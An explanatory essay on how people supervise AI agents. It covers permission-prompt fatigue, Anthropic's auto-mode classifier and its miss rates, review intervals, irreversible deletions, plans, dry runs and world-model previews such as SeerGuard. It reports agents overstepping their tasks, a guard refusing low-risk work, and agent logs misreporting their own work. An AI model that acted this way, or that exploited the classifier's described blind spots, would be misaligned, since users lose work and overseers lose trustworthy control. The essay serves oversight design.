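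The median is also a poor guide to total waiting time, which depends on the average. In Zhu and colleagues' data, one gap in ten lasted more than 20 minutes, and the average was 46.7 minutes because some developers left a session open for hours or days. An agent that stops 120 times is far more likely than one that stops six times to stop just after its supervisor has gone to lunch.

The developer spends much less time on the prompts than the agent spends waiting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Those who approved or refused all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action. At that rate, 120 prompts would take 16 minutes. For the other 84 minutes in the example, the developer would be busy elsewhere or unaware that the agent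 had stopped, like the operators who left aircraft circling in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

A permission prompt also gives the developer less information than Ferrell's operators had, who could see where the gripper had ended up. A prompt usually shows a command that has not run yet. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a Python script called setup.py, which could contain anything. Reading the finished code may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some actions leave no trace in it. For example, an agent might delete a file outside the project or send data to another computer.

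### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it edits anything. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully developers review commands. If 99% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful developer will approve 99% of them. Someone who rejects 30 of 1,000 prompts may have caught every dangerous command or none of them.

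According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who does not accept a plan can choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. A rejection may therefore mean that the user thought of a better idea or wanted one more detail. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to get involved, whereas permission prompts interrupt everyone. For these reasons, the 39% does not mean that users catch errors in plans 13 times as often.

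The two rejection rates are closer when counted per job. In the example above, a developer who rejects 3% of 120 prompts intervenes three or four times, and one who rejects 39% of six plans intervenes about twice. The second developer is interrupted a twentieth as often and can correct the direction of the work instead of a single command.

The ways users avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found automatic approval in 80. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk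 to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

### Planted commands

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

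The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a separate model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table is calculated from the totals that Anthropic reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

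Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier.

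These results warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, and some may have assumed the test environment was disposable. Developers who have spent weeks on a project would probably check commands more carefully, though it is hard to guess how much more.

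The experiment also measured only the share of dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

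In the same article, Anthropic reports testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases are harder than planted commands because the classifier often has to determine whether the user had agreed to the action. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

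Human reviewers did much better in Yan's experiment, where participants refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task. None of them worked in software, but they read descriptions in plain language and made only 18 decisions, seven of which concerned such actions. In Anthropic's study, a single dangerous command appeared in a session that could include more than 50 ordinary prompts. People who have recently refused an action are more likely to expect another problem.

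The two studies also differ in what counts as a failure. One unrequested action in Yan's study was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the participants who reviewed every action allowed it. Many of them may have wanted the call. Only 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that they were travelling.

### Approval fatigue

Testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw just one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was random. If slower, more careful testers reached fewer prompts, for example, that would explain part of the drop without fatigue.

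A similar trend appears over months of code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code per review. Approval of human-written pull requests fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

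The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable, but Yu and colleagues could not measure its quality. They consider habit more likely because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults, so the evidence does not settle the question.

Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. The paper warns toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. A tool that uses past approvals to decide what it may do without asking could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission.

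Yan's experiment shows that asking less often can fail as a remedy. One group set a rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed everything. Even counting the actions blocked by "never" rules, this group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed everything.

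The two approval rates are not fully comparable because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts. Setting a rule may also have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them answer the remaining ones more carefully.

The amount of information in a prompt may matter more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval methods and finds that the prompts people see most often, which show a raw command on one line, are also the least informative. Prompts to approve a file edit or a whole plan show far more detail.

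### Auto mode

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by taking most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode as a preview on 24 March, and all users could choose it from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. By the end of September the default applied to terminal sessions on every plan, according to the Anthropic changelog. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week for individual and team customers. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand.

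In auto mode, an action goes through up to three stages:

1. The user's own rules apply first, except for rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, because the user can usually undo such edits with version control.
3. The classifier reviews most of what remains, such as shell commands and connections to other computers.

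The version Anthropic described in March reviewed an action in two steps. A quick yes-or-no filter leaned towards blocking, so it stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. If the filter flagged an action, the model reasoned about it at length, which cut false alarms to 0.4%. This second step also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, raising the share missed in the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

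The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier that a dangerous action was safe.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In Yan's experiment, a model instead passed everything it found suspicious to the participants. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Sending a blocked action back to the agent avoids this problem, but the user may never consider why the agent tried it.

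Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a model graded the harm. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode than harmless sessions with manual approval.

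Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click OK every few steps will not make them safe. But he also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Calculating a step size

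Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, but an agent can also waste hours on safe ones, for instance by building the wrong feature. A person therefore still has to check from time to time that the work is on track. The right number of actions between checks depends on how much effort a check takes and how much work an undetected error would ruin.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measured result. Let *k* be the number of actions in an approval step, and define three other quantities:

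- *c* is the cost of one check, in seconds.
- *p* is the chance that any given action contains an error.
- *w* is the cost, in seconds, of each action wasted after an error.

One check covers *k* actions, so checking costs *c*/*k* per action. If errors are rare, the chance of one somewhere in the step is about *p* × *k*. An error is equally likely at any point, so on average about half of the step's actions come after it, and these waste *w* × *k*/2 seconds. Multiplying the two and dividing by *k* gives the expected waste per action. The total overhead per action is therefore

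c/k + p × w × k/2

The first term falls as steps get longer and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

k = √(2c / (p × w))

Suppose a check takes 60 seconds, one action in a hundred contains an error, and each wasted action takes 20 seconds. Then *k* is √600, or about 24 actions, and the overhead is about 4.9 seconds per action. Checking every action would take 60 seconds per action. Making the step half or twice as long raises the overhead by only a quarter. A developer therefore needs only a rough estimate of *p*, since one that is four times too high halves the step.

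This assumes that a check always finds an error. If it does so only with probability *q*, some errors survive into the next step or the one after. On average it takes 1/*q* checks to find one. The first comes half a step after the error, and each further check comes a full step later, so the number of wasted actions rises from *k*/2 to *k* × (1/*q* − 1/2). The best step size becomes

k = √(c / (p × w × (1/q − 1/2)))

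With the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, *k* falls from 24 to about 7. The formula seems to show that a supervisor who misses many errors should check more often, to have more chances to notice each one.

This can backfire because the formula treats *q* as fixed, while more frequent checks may make the supervisor less careful. If *q* drops to 5%, as it did for testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, the formula gives a step of four actions. That means still more prompts, which may lower *q* again, until the supervisor is answering prompts almost constantly and catching very little.

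A slower, better check is one solution. The table compares the cases using the same *p* and *w*. The last row assumes that a three-minute check, with a clear summary and test results, would catch 80% of errors.

| Cost of a check | Chance of catching an error | Best step size | Overhead per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 100% | 24 actions | 4.9 s |
| 60 s | 13.6% | 7 actions | 18.1 s |
| 60 s | 5% | 4 actions | 30.6 s |
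| 180 s | 80% | 35 actions | 10.4 s |

The three-minute check takes three times as long as a quick one, but the total overhead is lower than with either of the careless checks. It also needs only three or four interruptions in a job of 120 actions, compared with about 30 in the 5% case. Other remedies, such as making users wait before they can answer or holding back an agent's changes until someone commits them, would have to improve *q* enough to justify the time they add.

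The catch rates in the table are for dangerous commands, and people may be better or worse at noticing that an agent has misunderstood its task. The 80% figure is a guess. Reviewers of whole pull requests in Yu and colleagues' study also became more approving with practice, so supervisors can still approve out of habit when the steps are larger.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The calculation above assumes that the developer can discard the work done since the last error and start again from there. This assumption fails if an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database. A later check will find the loss but cannot reverse it, whether it comes one action later or 24. The developer has to check the deletion before it happens, whatever the value of *k*.

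Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on the possible loss. Let *r* be the chance that this particular action is a mistake and *L* the loss if it is. With the cost *c* and catch rate *q* as before, the check pays for itself if

r × q × L > c

For example, if one deletion in a hundred is a mistake and a one-minute check catches 80% of mistakes, the check is worth making when a mistaken deletion would take more than about two hours to repair. If the check catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 12 hours. Even an inattentive supervisor should therefore check before deleting something that would take a week to rebuild.

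Auto mode blocks many actions of this kind by default. The examples in Anthropic's documentation include mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live databases, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. Claude Code also checks for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them. The user can clear many of these blocks but must name the specific thing at risk. For example, telling the agent "You can force-push" does not permit it to overwrite a branch's history, because the user has not named the branch.

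The list only helps if the software recognises what a command will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show users whether they could recover from an action. This is fairly easy to work out for a command that deletes a named file, but much harder for a script that chooses which files to delete as it runs.

A tool also needs a safe response when nobody answers. According to Anthropic, since 23 September 2026 Claude Code has refused a dangerous delete command and suggested that the agent rewrite it if the user does not answer the prompt within two minutes. The aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment instead fired after 30 seconds unless the operator objected. Refusing by default loses a little time if the deletion was correct, but it prevents a supervisor's absence from causing a permanent loss.

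### When an agent should stop and ask

A fixed step size spaces checks evenly through a job, regardless of when they would be most useful. Black's students instead stopped to look mostly during the final alignment. Researchers have recently begun to study when an AI agent should stop, especially when its instructions leave something out.

*LHAW* (2026) describes three drawbacks of asking a question. It interrupts the person, it delays the work, and too many questions wear down the person's trust. An ideal agent would ask only when the value of the answer outweighs these drawbacks. That value also changes during a job. In an example from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), an agent takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. The answer would have been much more useful at the start.

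How quickly a clarification loses its value depends on what information is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* found that clarifying the goal had lost nearly all its value by the time an agent was 10% of the way through its task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. In a task of 120 actions, questions about the goal would therefore belong in the first 12. This supports approving a plan before the work begins, even if later steps are long.

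An agent can ask a question and keep working. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. It can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

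Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it suggests that the records do not contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is there, and that a search finds it half the time if it is. The first search then has a 25% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

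Wang and colleagues show that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking sooner. The person can then reply while the agent is busy, so the response time adds little or no delay. In Ferrell's terms, the wait overlaps with the next move. Permission prompts lack this advantage if the agent has to stop at each one.

They also prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always best, because answering one agent delays all the others. Their method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules in 864 simulated cases. But the model assumes the person always answers correctly and never gets tired. If every question made the next answer a little less reliable, agents would probably have to search longer before asking.

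People seem to want some control over when an agent checks in with them. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) wrote detailed conditions for when an AI doing long-running work should do so, partly to slow it down enough that they could keep up. According to Anthropic, auto mode instead encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. Users who want to settle the goal with the agent first therefore have to tell it so, or start by asking for a plan.

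## Previews of what an AI agent is about to do

An agent's plan previews its work, but it gives a supervisor less information than a predictive display gave the operator of a space robot. The plan corresponds only to the operator's command, not to the movement the display predicted. To see the plan's effect, the supervisor needs the exact change the agent proposes to make or a simulation of the result.

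For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old newsletters from a mailbox and unsubscribe from them. The agent would have to decide what counts as a newsletter, find the messages, delete them and contact the senders. It could make a mistake at any of these steps, and each kind of preview exposes different mistakes.

### Plans written by the agent

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that works with its user to browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and work starts only when the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a computer program could describe more complicated work, but users would find it harder to read.

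Mozannar and colleagues expect planning together to help mainly because a misunderstanding is easier to correct before the work than after it. Users can also add what they know to the plan. If the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change that step. A user who has agreed to a plan may also not need to watch the work so closely.

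Cocoa, an earlier system for scientific research, has a similar editable plan in which either the user or the agent can carry out each step. Some systems do not let users edit the plan themselves. In the scheme by Feng and colleagues, a user acting as a collaborator can edit the plan, while a user acting as a consultant comments on it and the agent rewrites it.

For the mailbox, the plan might be to find newsletters more than a year old, delete them, and unsubscribe from their senders. The user may notice that the last step would stop a newsletter they still read. But the plan does not show how the agent will recognise a newsletter. If the agent searches for the word "unsubscribe," it will also find receipts from an airline that puts an unsubscribe link in every email.

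In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested how people use such plans. Each of 24 people did two similar spreadsheet tasks, such as making a budget and a schedule, one with a planning agent and one without it. The planning agent asked questions, then wrote a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Ten people changed the first plan they saw. Only two edited the steps directly, although 14 praised the option to do so.

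The agent's questions had more influence than its plan. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions, and their answers contained an average of 4.1 requirements per task, while reading the plan prompted only 0.7. Participants took longer with planning (10.4 minutes against 8.8) but needed fewer rounds of correction afterwards. They preferred working with planning, though the finished spreadsheets were much the same. The tasks were short, which limited how much work a wrong approach could waste, so planning may help more on longer tasks.

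*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports that taking part in planning did not make users' trust match the agent's reliability. Users improved weak plans but sometimes spoiled good ones. Getting involved while the agent carried out the plan helped more consistently.

### Checking an agent's account of its work

A reasonable plan can still produce a wrong answer, and people may accept the answer because the plan was reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies mostly concern review after a run, so they are indirect evidence about previews. But the participants relied on steps, summaries and reasons that the agent had written, which is much the same material that people use when they review a preview.

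In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the normal interface, which let them edit the plan, watch the browser and take over. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or the time limit, the person and agent together got the answer wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium tickets with annual passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

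Being able to edit the plan had not prevented these errors. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two people noticed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that many such choices come up during the work and that nobody could have predicted them during planning.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and participants could still open the full record. For each type of summary, participants judged two wrong answers and one correct answer.

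| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed logical. The flowchart drew the most attention to the process and had the worst results. The specification instead listed conditions the answer had to meet. However, each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification, and they turned to the full record more often because they wanted context that it left out.

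For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

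Participants judged 77% of answers correctly (37 of 48) with the new interface and 73% (35 of 48) with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting good answers.

When people did catch an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Confidence rose more clearly, and it rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

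One likely reason is that the symbols were based on the agent's own record, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Making an agent's account easier to read can therefore make its mistakes more convincing. A preview in the same style, such as a plan with every requirement ticked, might well have the same effect.

### Diffs and dry runs

Ordinary software can show a change without relying on the agent's description of it. A diff compares two versions of a file and marks the lines that an edit would add or remove. A dry run simulates a command without making its changes. For example, the version-control program Git can list the files that a clean-up command would delete. In many databases, a program can delete records inside a transaction, count them, and cancel the transaction so that nothing changes.

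Previewing an edit as a diff is like predicting an arm's movement through free space. The computer can work out the direct effect exactly from the starting position and the command. The arm's path is harder to predict once it touches something, and a diff similarly does not show how the rest of the system will react. For example, a diff can show that an edit changes a number from 30 to 300, but not that the website will then time out.

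In the mailbox example, a dry run of the deletion lists 3,120 messages, including 14 airline receipts. The user can now find the mistake that the plan left out, but only by looking in the right place. If they check 50 messages at random, the chance of seeing at least one receipt is

1 − (1 − 14/3120)⁵⁰ ≈ 20%

If the list groups the messages by sender, the airline might appear on one of 60 lines and be much easier to spot. The same information can make a good or a poor preview, depending on how it is arranged.

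A dry run can also go out of date. If the agent repeats its search after the user approves the list, it may delete messages the user never saw. It is safer to delete only the 3,106 messages left on the approved list. Teleprogramming was similar in that the operator's rehearsal produced the robot's commands.

Not every action has a built-in dry run. If the agent writes its own script to delete the messages, it also has to write the dry run, so the preview again depends on the agent. A programming mistake may make the dry run behave differently from the actual deletion.

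### Rehearsal on a copy

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act without affecting the real system. If it contains a copy of the user's data, the agent can do the whole job there first, and the user can inspect the result. A sandbox used this way is like a planning simulator, in which the operator of a space robot rehearsed a movement before sending the command.

A copy of a digital system can be far more accurate than a model of a satellite or of the ground on Mars. A database administrator can restore a backup and get the same records, rules and software as the original. If deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's invoices, it will do so in the copy too.

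A rehearsal is particularly useful when mistakes are hard to reverse. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Computer-Using World Model* that office software is largely deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state gives the same result. Experimenting on the real document is still unsafe, because undo works only in some situations and a single error can damage a file.

Running the clean-up on a copy of the mailbox might show the user that the mail program deletes a whole conversation whenever one message in it matches. The dry run listed only the matching messages, but the clean-up also deletes 45 replies the user wrote.

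A sandboxed copy of the mailbox cannot show what happens when the agent unsubscribes from a mailing list. If the sandbox blocks messages to the outside world, this step remains untested, and if it lets them through, the agent really does unsubscribe. An engineer could build a fake version of the sender's website, but it would respond only as the engineer expected. It might not reflect, for example, that one publisher treats the request as cancelling a paid subscription. The copy also leaves out other people, such as a colleague who shares the mailbox and still needs one of the messages.

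Even an exact copy goes out of date. New messages arrive in the real mailbox during the rehearsal, and other programs may change a live database thousands of times an hour. So a rehearsal is better evidence that a method works than that it will give the same result later.

### Models that predict the next screen

Users cannot copy another company's website to test an agent's action on it, but a world model can estimate the result. Researchers train such a model on records of past actions to predict the next state from the current state and a proposed action.

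Guan and colleagues trained a model that previews an agent's actions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The model first describes in words what an action will change, then edits the current screenshot to match, so it doesn't have to predict the whole screen when most of it stays the same. An agent can use the predicted screenshots to compare several actions before choosing one. In one example, an agent had to add a password to a workbook, and the predicted screenshots helped it choose the "Protect Workbook" button.

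The predictions were only moderately accurate. Guan and colleagues tested whether an agent chose the same action when given the model's description of the next screen as when given the real screen. It did so in 56% of cases with one language model and 47% with another. The predicted pictures raised a GPT-4o agent's task score from 45.6% to 47.2%. All four agents in the test did worse with both the picture and the description than with the picture alone, perhaps because the two sometimes conflicted.

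*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, covers more kinds of work, including terminal commands, web pages and phone apps. Its larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 on 2,170 predictions, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Another AI model produced these scores by comparing each prediction with the real result and rating its format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness. The predictions were weakest on facts. A model can learn what a list of files looks like, but it cannot work out the contents of a file it has never seen. In the mailbox, it could predict that a search will return a list of messages, but not that 14 of them will be airline receipts.

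*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions on phones. Before each action, a model separate from the agent describes the likely result and labels it safe or unsafe. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing.

Used as a guard, SeerGuard prevented harm but also interfered with low-risk tasks. Going by the published scores, an agent based on GPT-5.1 completed 37% of 150 high-risk tasks without it and 13% with it. But refusals left 22% of 100 low-risk tasks unfinished with SeerGuard, up from 1% without it. If the guard asked a person instead of refusing, many of its questions would be false alarms.

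Predicting an action's result is difficult partly because the screen does not show everything that affects it. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests this with 800 pairs of situations on Android phones. Both situations in a pair have the same screen and the same next action, but the results differ because of something hidden, such as the text on the clipboard or a timer's deadline. Two world models that were given only the screen and the action never predicted both results of a pair correctly.

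That zero is not very surprising, because a model that receives the same input twice has no basis for predicting two different results. The test therefore shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs in normal use. When given all the earlier screens and actions, the models solved about half of the clipboard pairs but few of the others. The researchers then trained another model to work out the hidden facts from that history, and with its help the two world models got about 80% of pairs right. On a general set of phone tasks, the same addition raised one agent's success rate only from 58.6% to 60.3%, perhaps because few of those tasks depended on hidden facts.

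Hidden facts often determine whether an action can be undone. A predicted picture of the mailbox may correctly show that the newsletters are gone, but whether the user can recover them depends on how long the program keeps deleted messages, a setting that may be on another screen. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a saved and an unsaved document, which may differ by one character in the title bar.

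Small visual changes cause a related problem. *PrecogUI* (2026) predicts only the type and position of each element on the next screen. It gets 89.4% of the types right, but it can misjudge confirmation dialogs that barely change the layout. Such a model may represent a "Delete permanently" button much like a "Cancel" button, so high average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it previews the actions a supervisor most needs to check.

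Some researchers are moving away from predictions that people could look at. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a model that predicts the consequences of an action as internal numbers, without drawing a screen. It works faster than models that draw pictures and helps agents more, but a human supervisor cannot read the numbers, so someone would have to translate them into words or pictures. In all these studies, an agent or an automatic guard used the predictions, and none of the studies measured whether people make better decisions when they see a predicted screen.

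### Keeping the preview separate from the agent

JPL's phantom robot moved according to a model of the arm's geometry. If the real arm had a loose joint, the phantom still showed where an arm without that fault would go, and the operator could see the difference when the camera picture arrived.

An agent's plan lacks this separation. If the agent treats every message with an unsubscribe link as a newsletter, that mistake affects both the plan and the deletions, and the agent's later report may repeat it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two.

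Using separate agents to plan and carry out the work helps only partly. In early tests by Kumar and colleagues, a single agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning, so they created a planning agent with no editing tools and a second agent to carry out the plan. This reliably enforced the user's approval. But both agents used the same language model and shared the conversation, so a misunderstanding in the plan could easily carry over into the work.

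A world model that is separate from the agent can still make the same errors. The researchers built SeerGuard's world model from Qwen3-VL, which also powered one of the agents it guarded. If Qwen3-VL misreads a certain kind of warning, both the world model and that agent might misread it. The results showed no obvious sign of this, since SeerGuard reduced the share of high-risk tasks completed to about 13% both for that agent and for the one based on GPT-5.1. But the comparison is too coarse to rule out shared errors on particular kinds of action.

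Diffs, dry runs and sandbox copies are more independent because the software that will make the change also produces the preview. A program can also compare the preview with the result, which is an automatic version of laying the phantom over the camera picture. If the user approved the deletion of 3,106 messages, a program can count the deleted messages and raise an alarm if there are 3,151. The user would then learn about the 45 lost replies without a rehearsal, but only after the deletion.

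However, independence does not help if the user's request was the problem. If a user asks the agent to delete old newsletters, forgetting that they need them for a tax claim, every preview may correctly show the deletion. A plan or a question from the agent is then more useful than an exact list, because it may prompt the user to reconsider the goal.

### The time it takes to read a preview

With a predictive display, the operator of a space robot did not have to wait for the delayed picture. An AI agent's supervisor usually has no such delay, and a preview adds a wait if the agent has to stop until someone has read it.

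The operator also saw the arm's position at a glance, whereas most previews of an agent's work are text. Reading all 3,120 entries in the dry run would take 104 minutes at two seconds a line, and the user could probably clear the mailbox by hand in less time. Reading the list of 60 senders would take three minutes at three seconds each.

Judging the content can take much longer than reading it. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people spent nearly four minutes on each answer, and many repeated at least part of the agent's search themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that users of Cocoa spent more time inspecting the agent's output than on anything else.

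An automatic guard can check previews faster than a person. SeerGuard took about 1.7 seconds per action, and one agent's average task time fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes with it because the guard ended some tasks early. A person could review only the actions the guard flags, which would save time if it missed little and raised few false alarms. However, SeerGuard's refusals on low-risk tasks suggest that it is not yet selective enough.

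Sometimes the quickest option is to make the action reversible and skip the preview. The agent could move the newsletters to a separate folder and delete them after a month. The user would then check the real result instead of a prediction that could be wrong, and could put the airline receipts back when they needed them. The user would still need to check before the agent unsubscribes from anything, because a publisher might not restore a cancelled subscription.

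## Measuring how long an AI agent can be left alone

After approving a plan or preview, a supervisor has to decide when to check the agent's work again. In the robot experiments, that depended on each robot's neglect time. AI companies and researchers publish several figures for AI agents that resemble neglect times but measure something else.

### Four ways to time an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a payment page to a shop's website, a job that would take a skilled person four hours. The agent starts at 10:00. At 10:15 it misreads how the shop stores its prices, and everything it builds afterwards is wrong. At 10:40 it stops to ask a question. Meanwhile, a second agent has spent 20 minutes writing tests. This job can be timed in four different ways.

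| Measure | What it counts | In this job |
|---|---|---|
| Time between interruptions | How long the agent works before it stops or someone stops it | 40 minutes |
| Neglect time | How long the work stays acceptable without human attention | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon | How long a task the agent can complete at a given success rate, timed by how long a person needs | One failure on a four-hour task |
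| Total running time | The working time of all the person's agents added together | 60 minutes |

If a developer left an agent alone for 40 minutes but should have come back after 15, the logs would still show 40 minutes of independent work. Neglect time and the time horizon are both estimated from many runs, so a single job gives only one observation for each.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which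 the predicted chance of success is 50%.

A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

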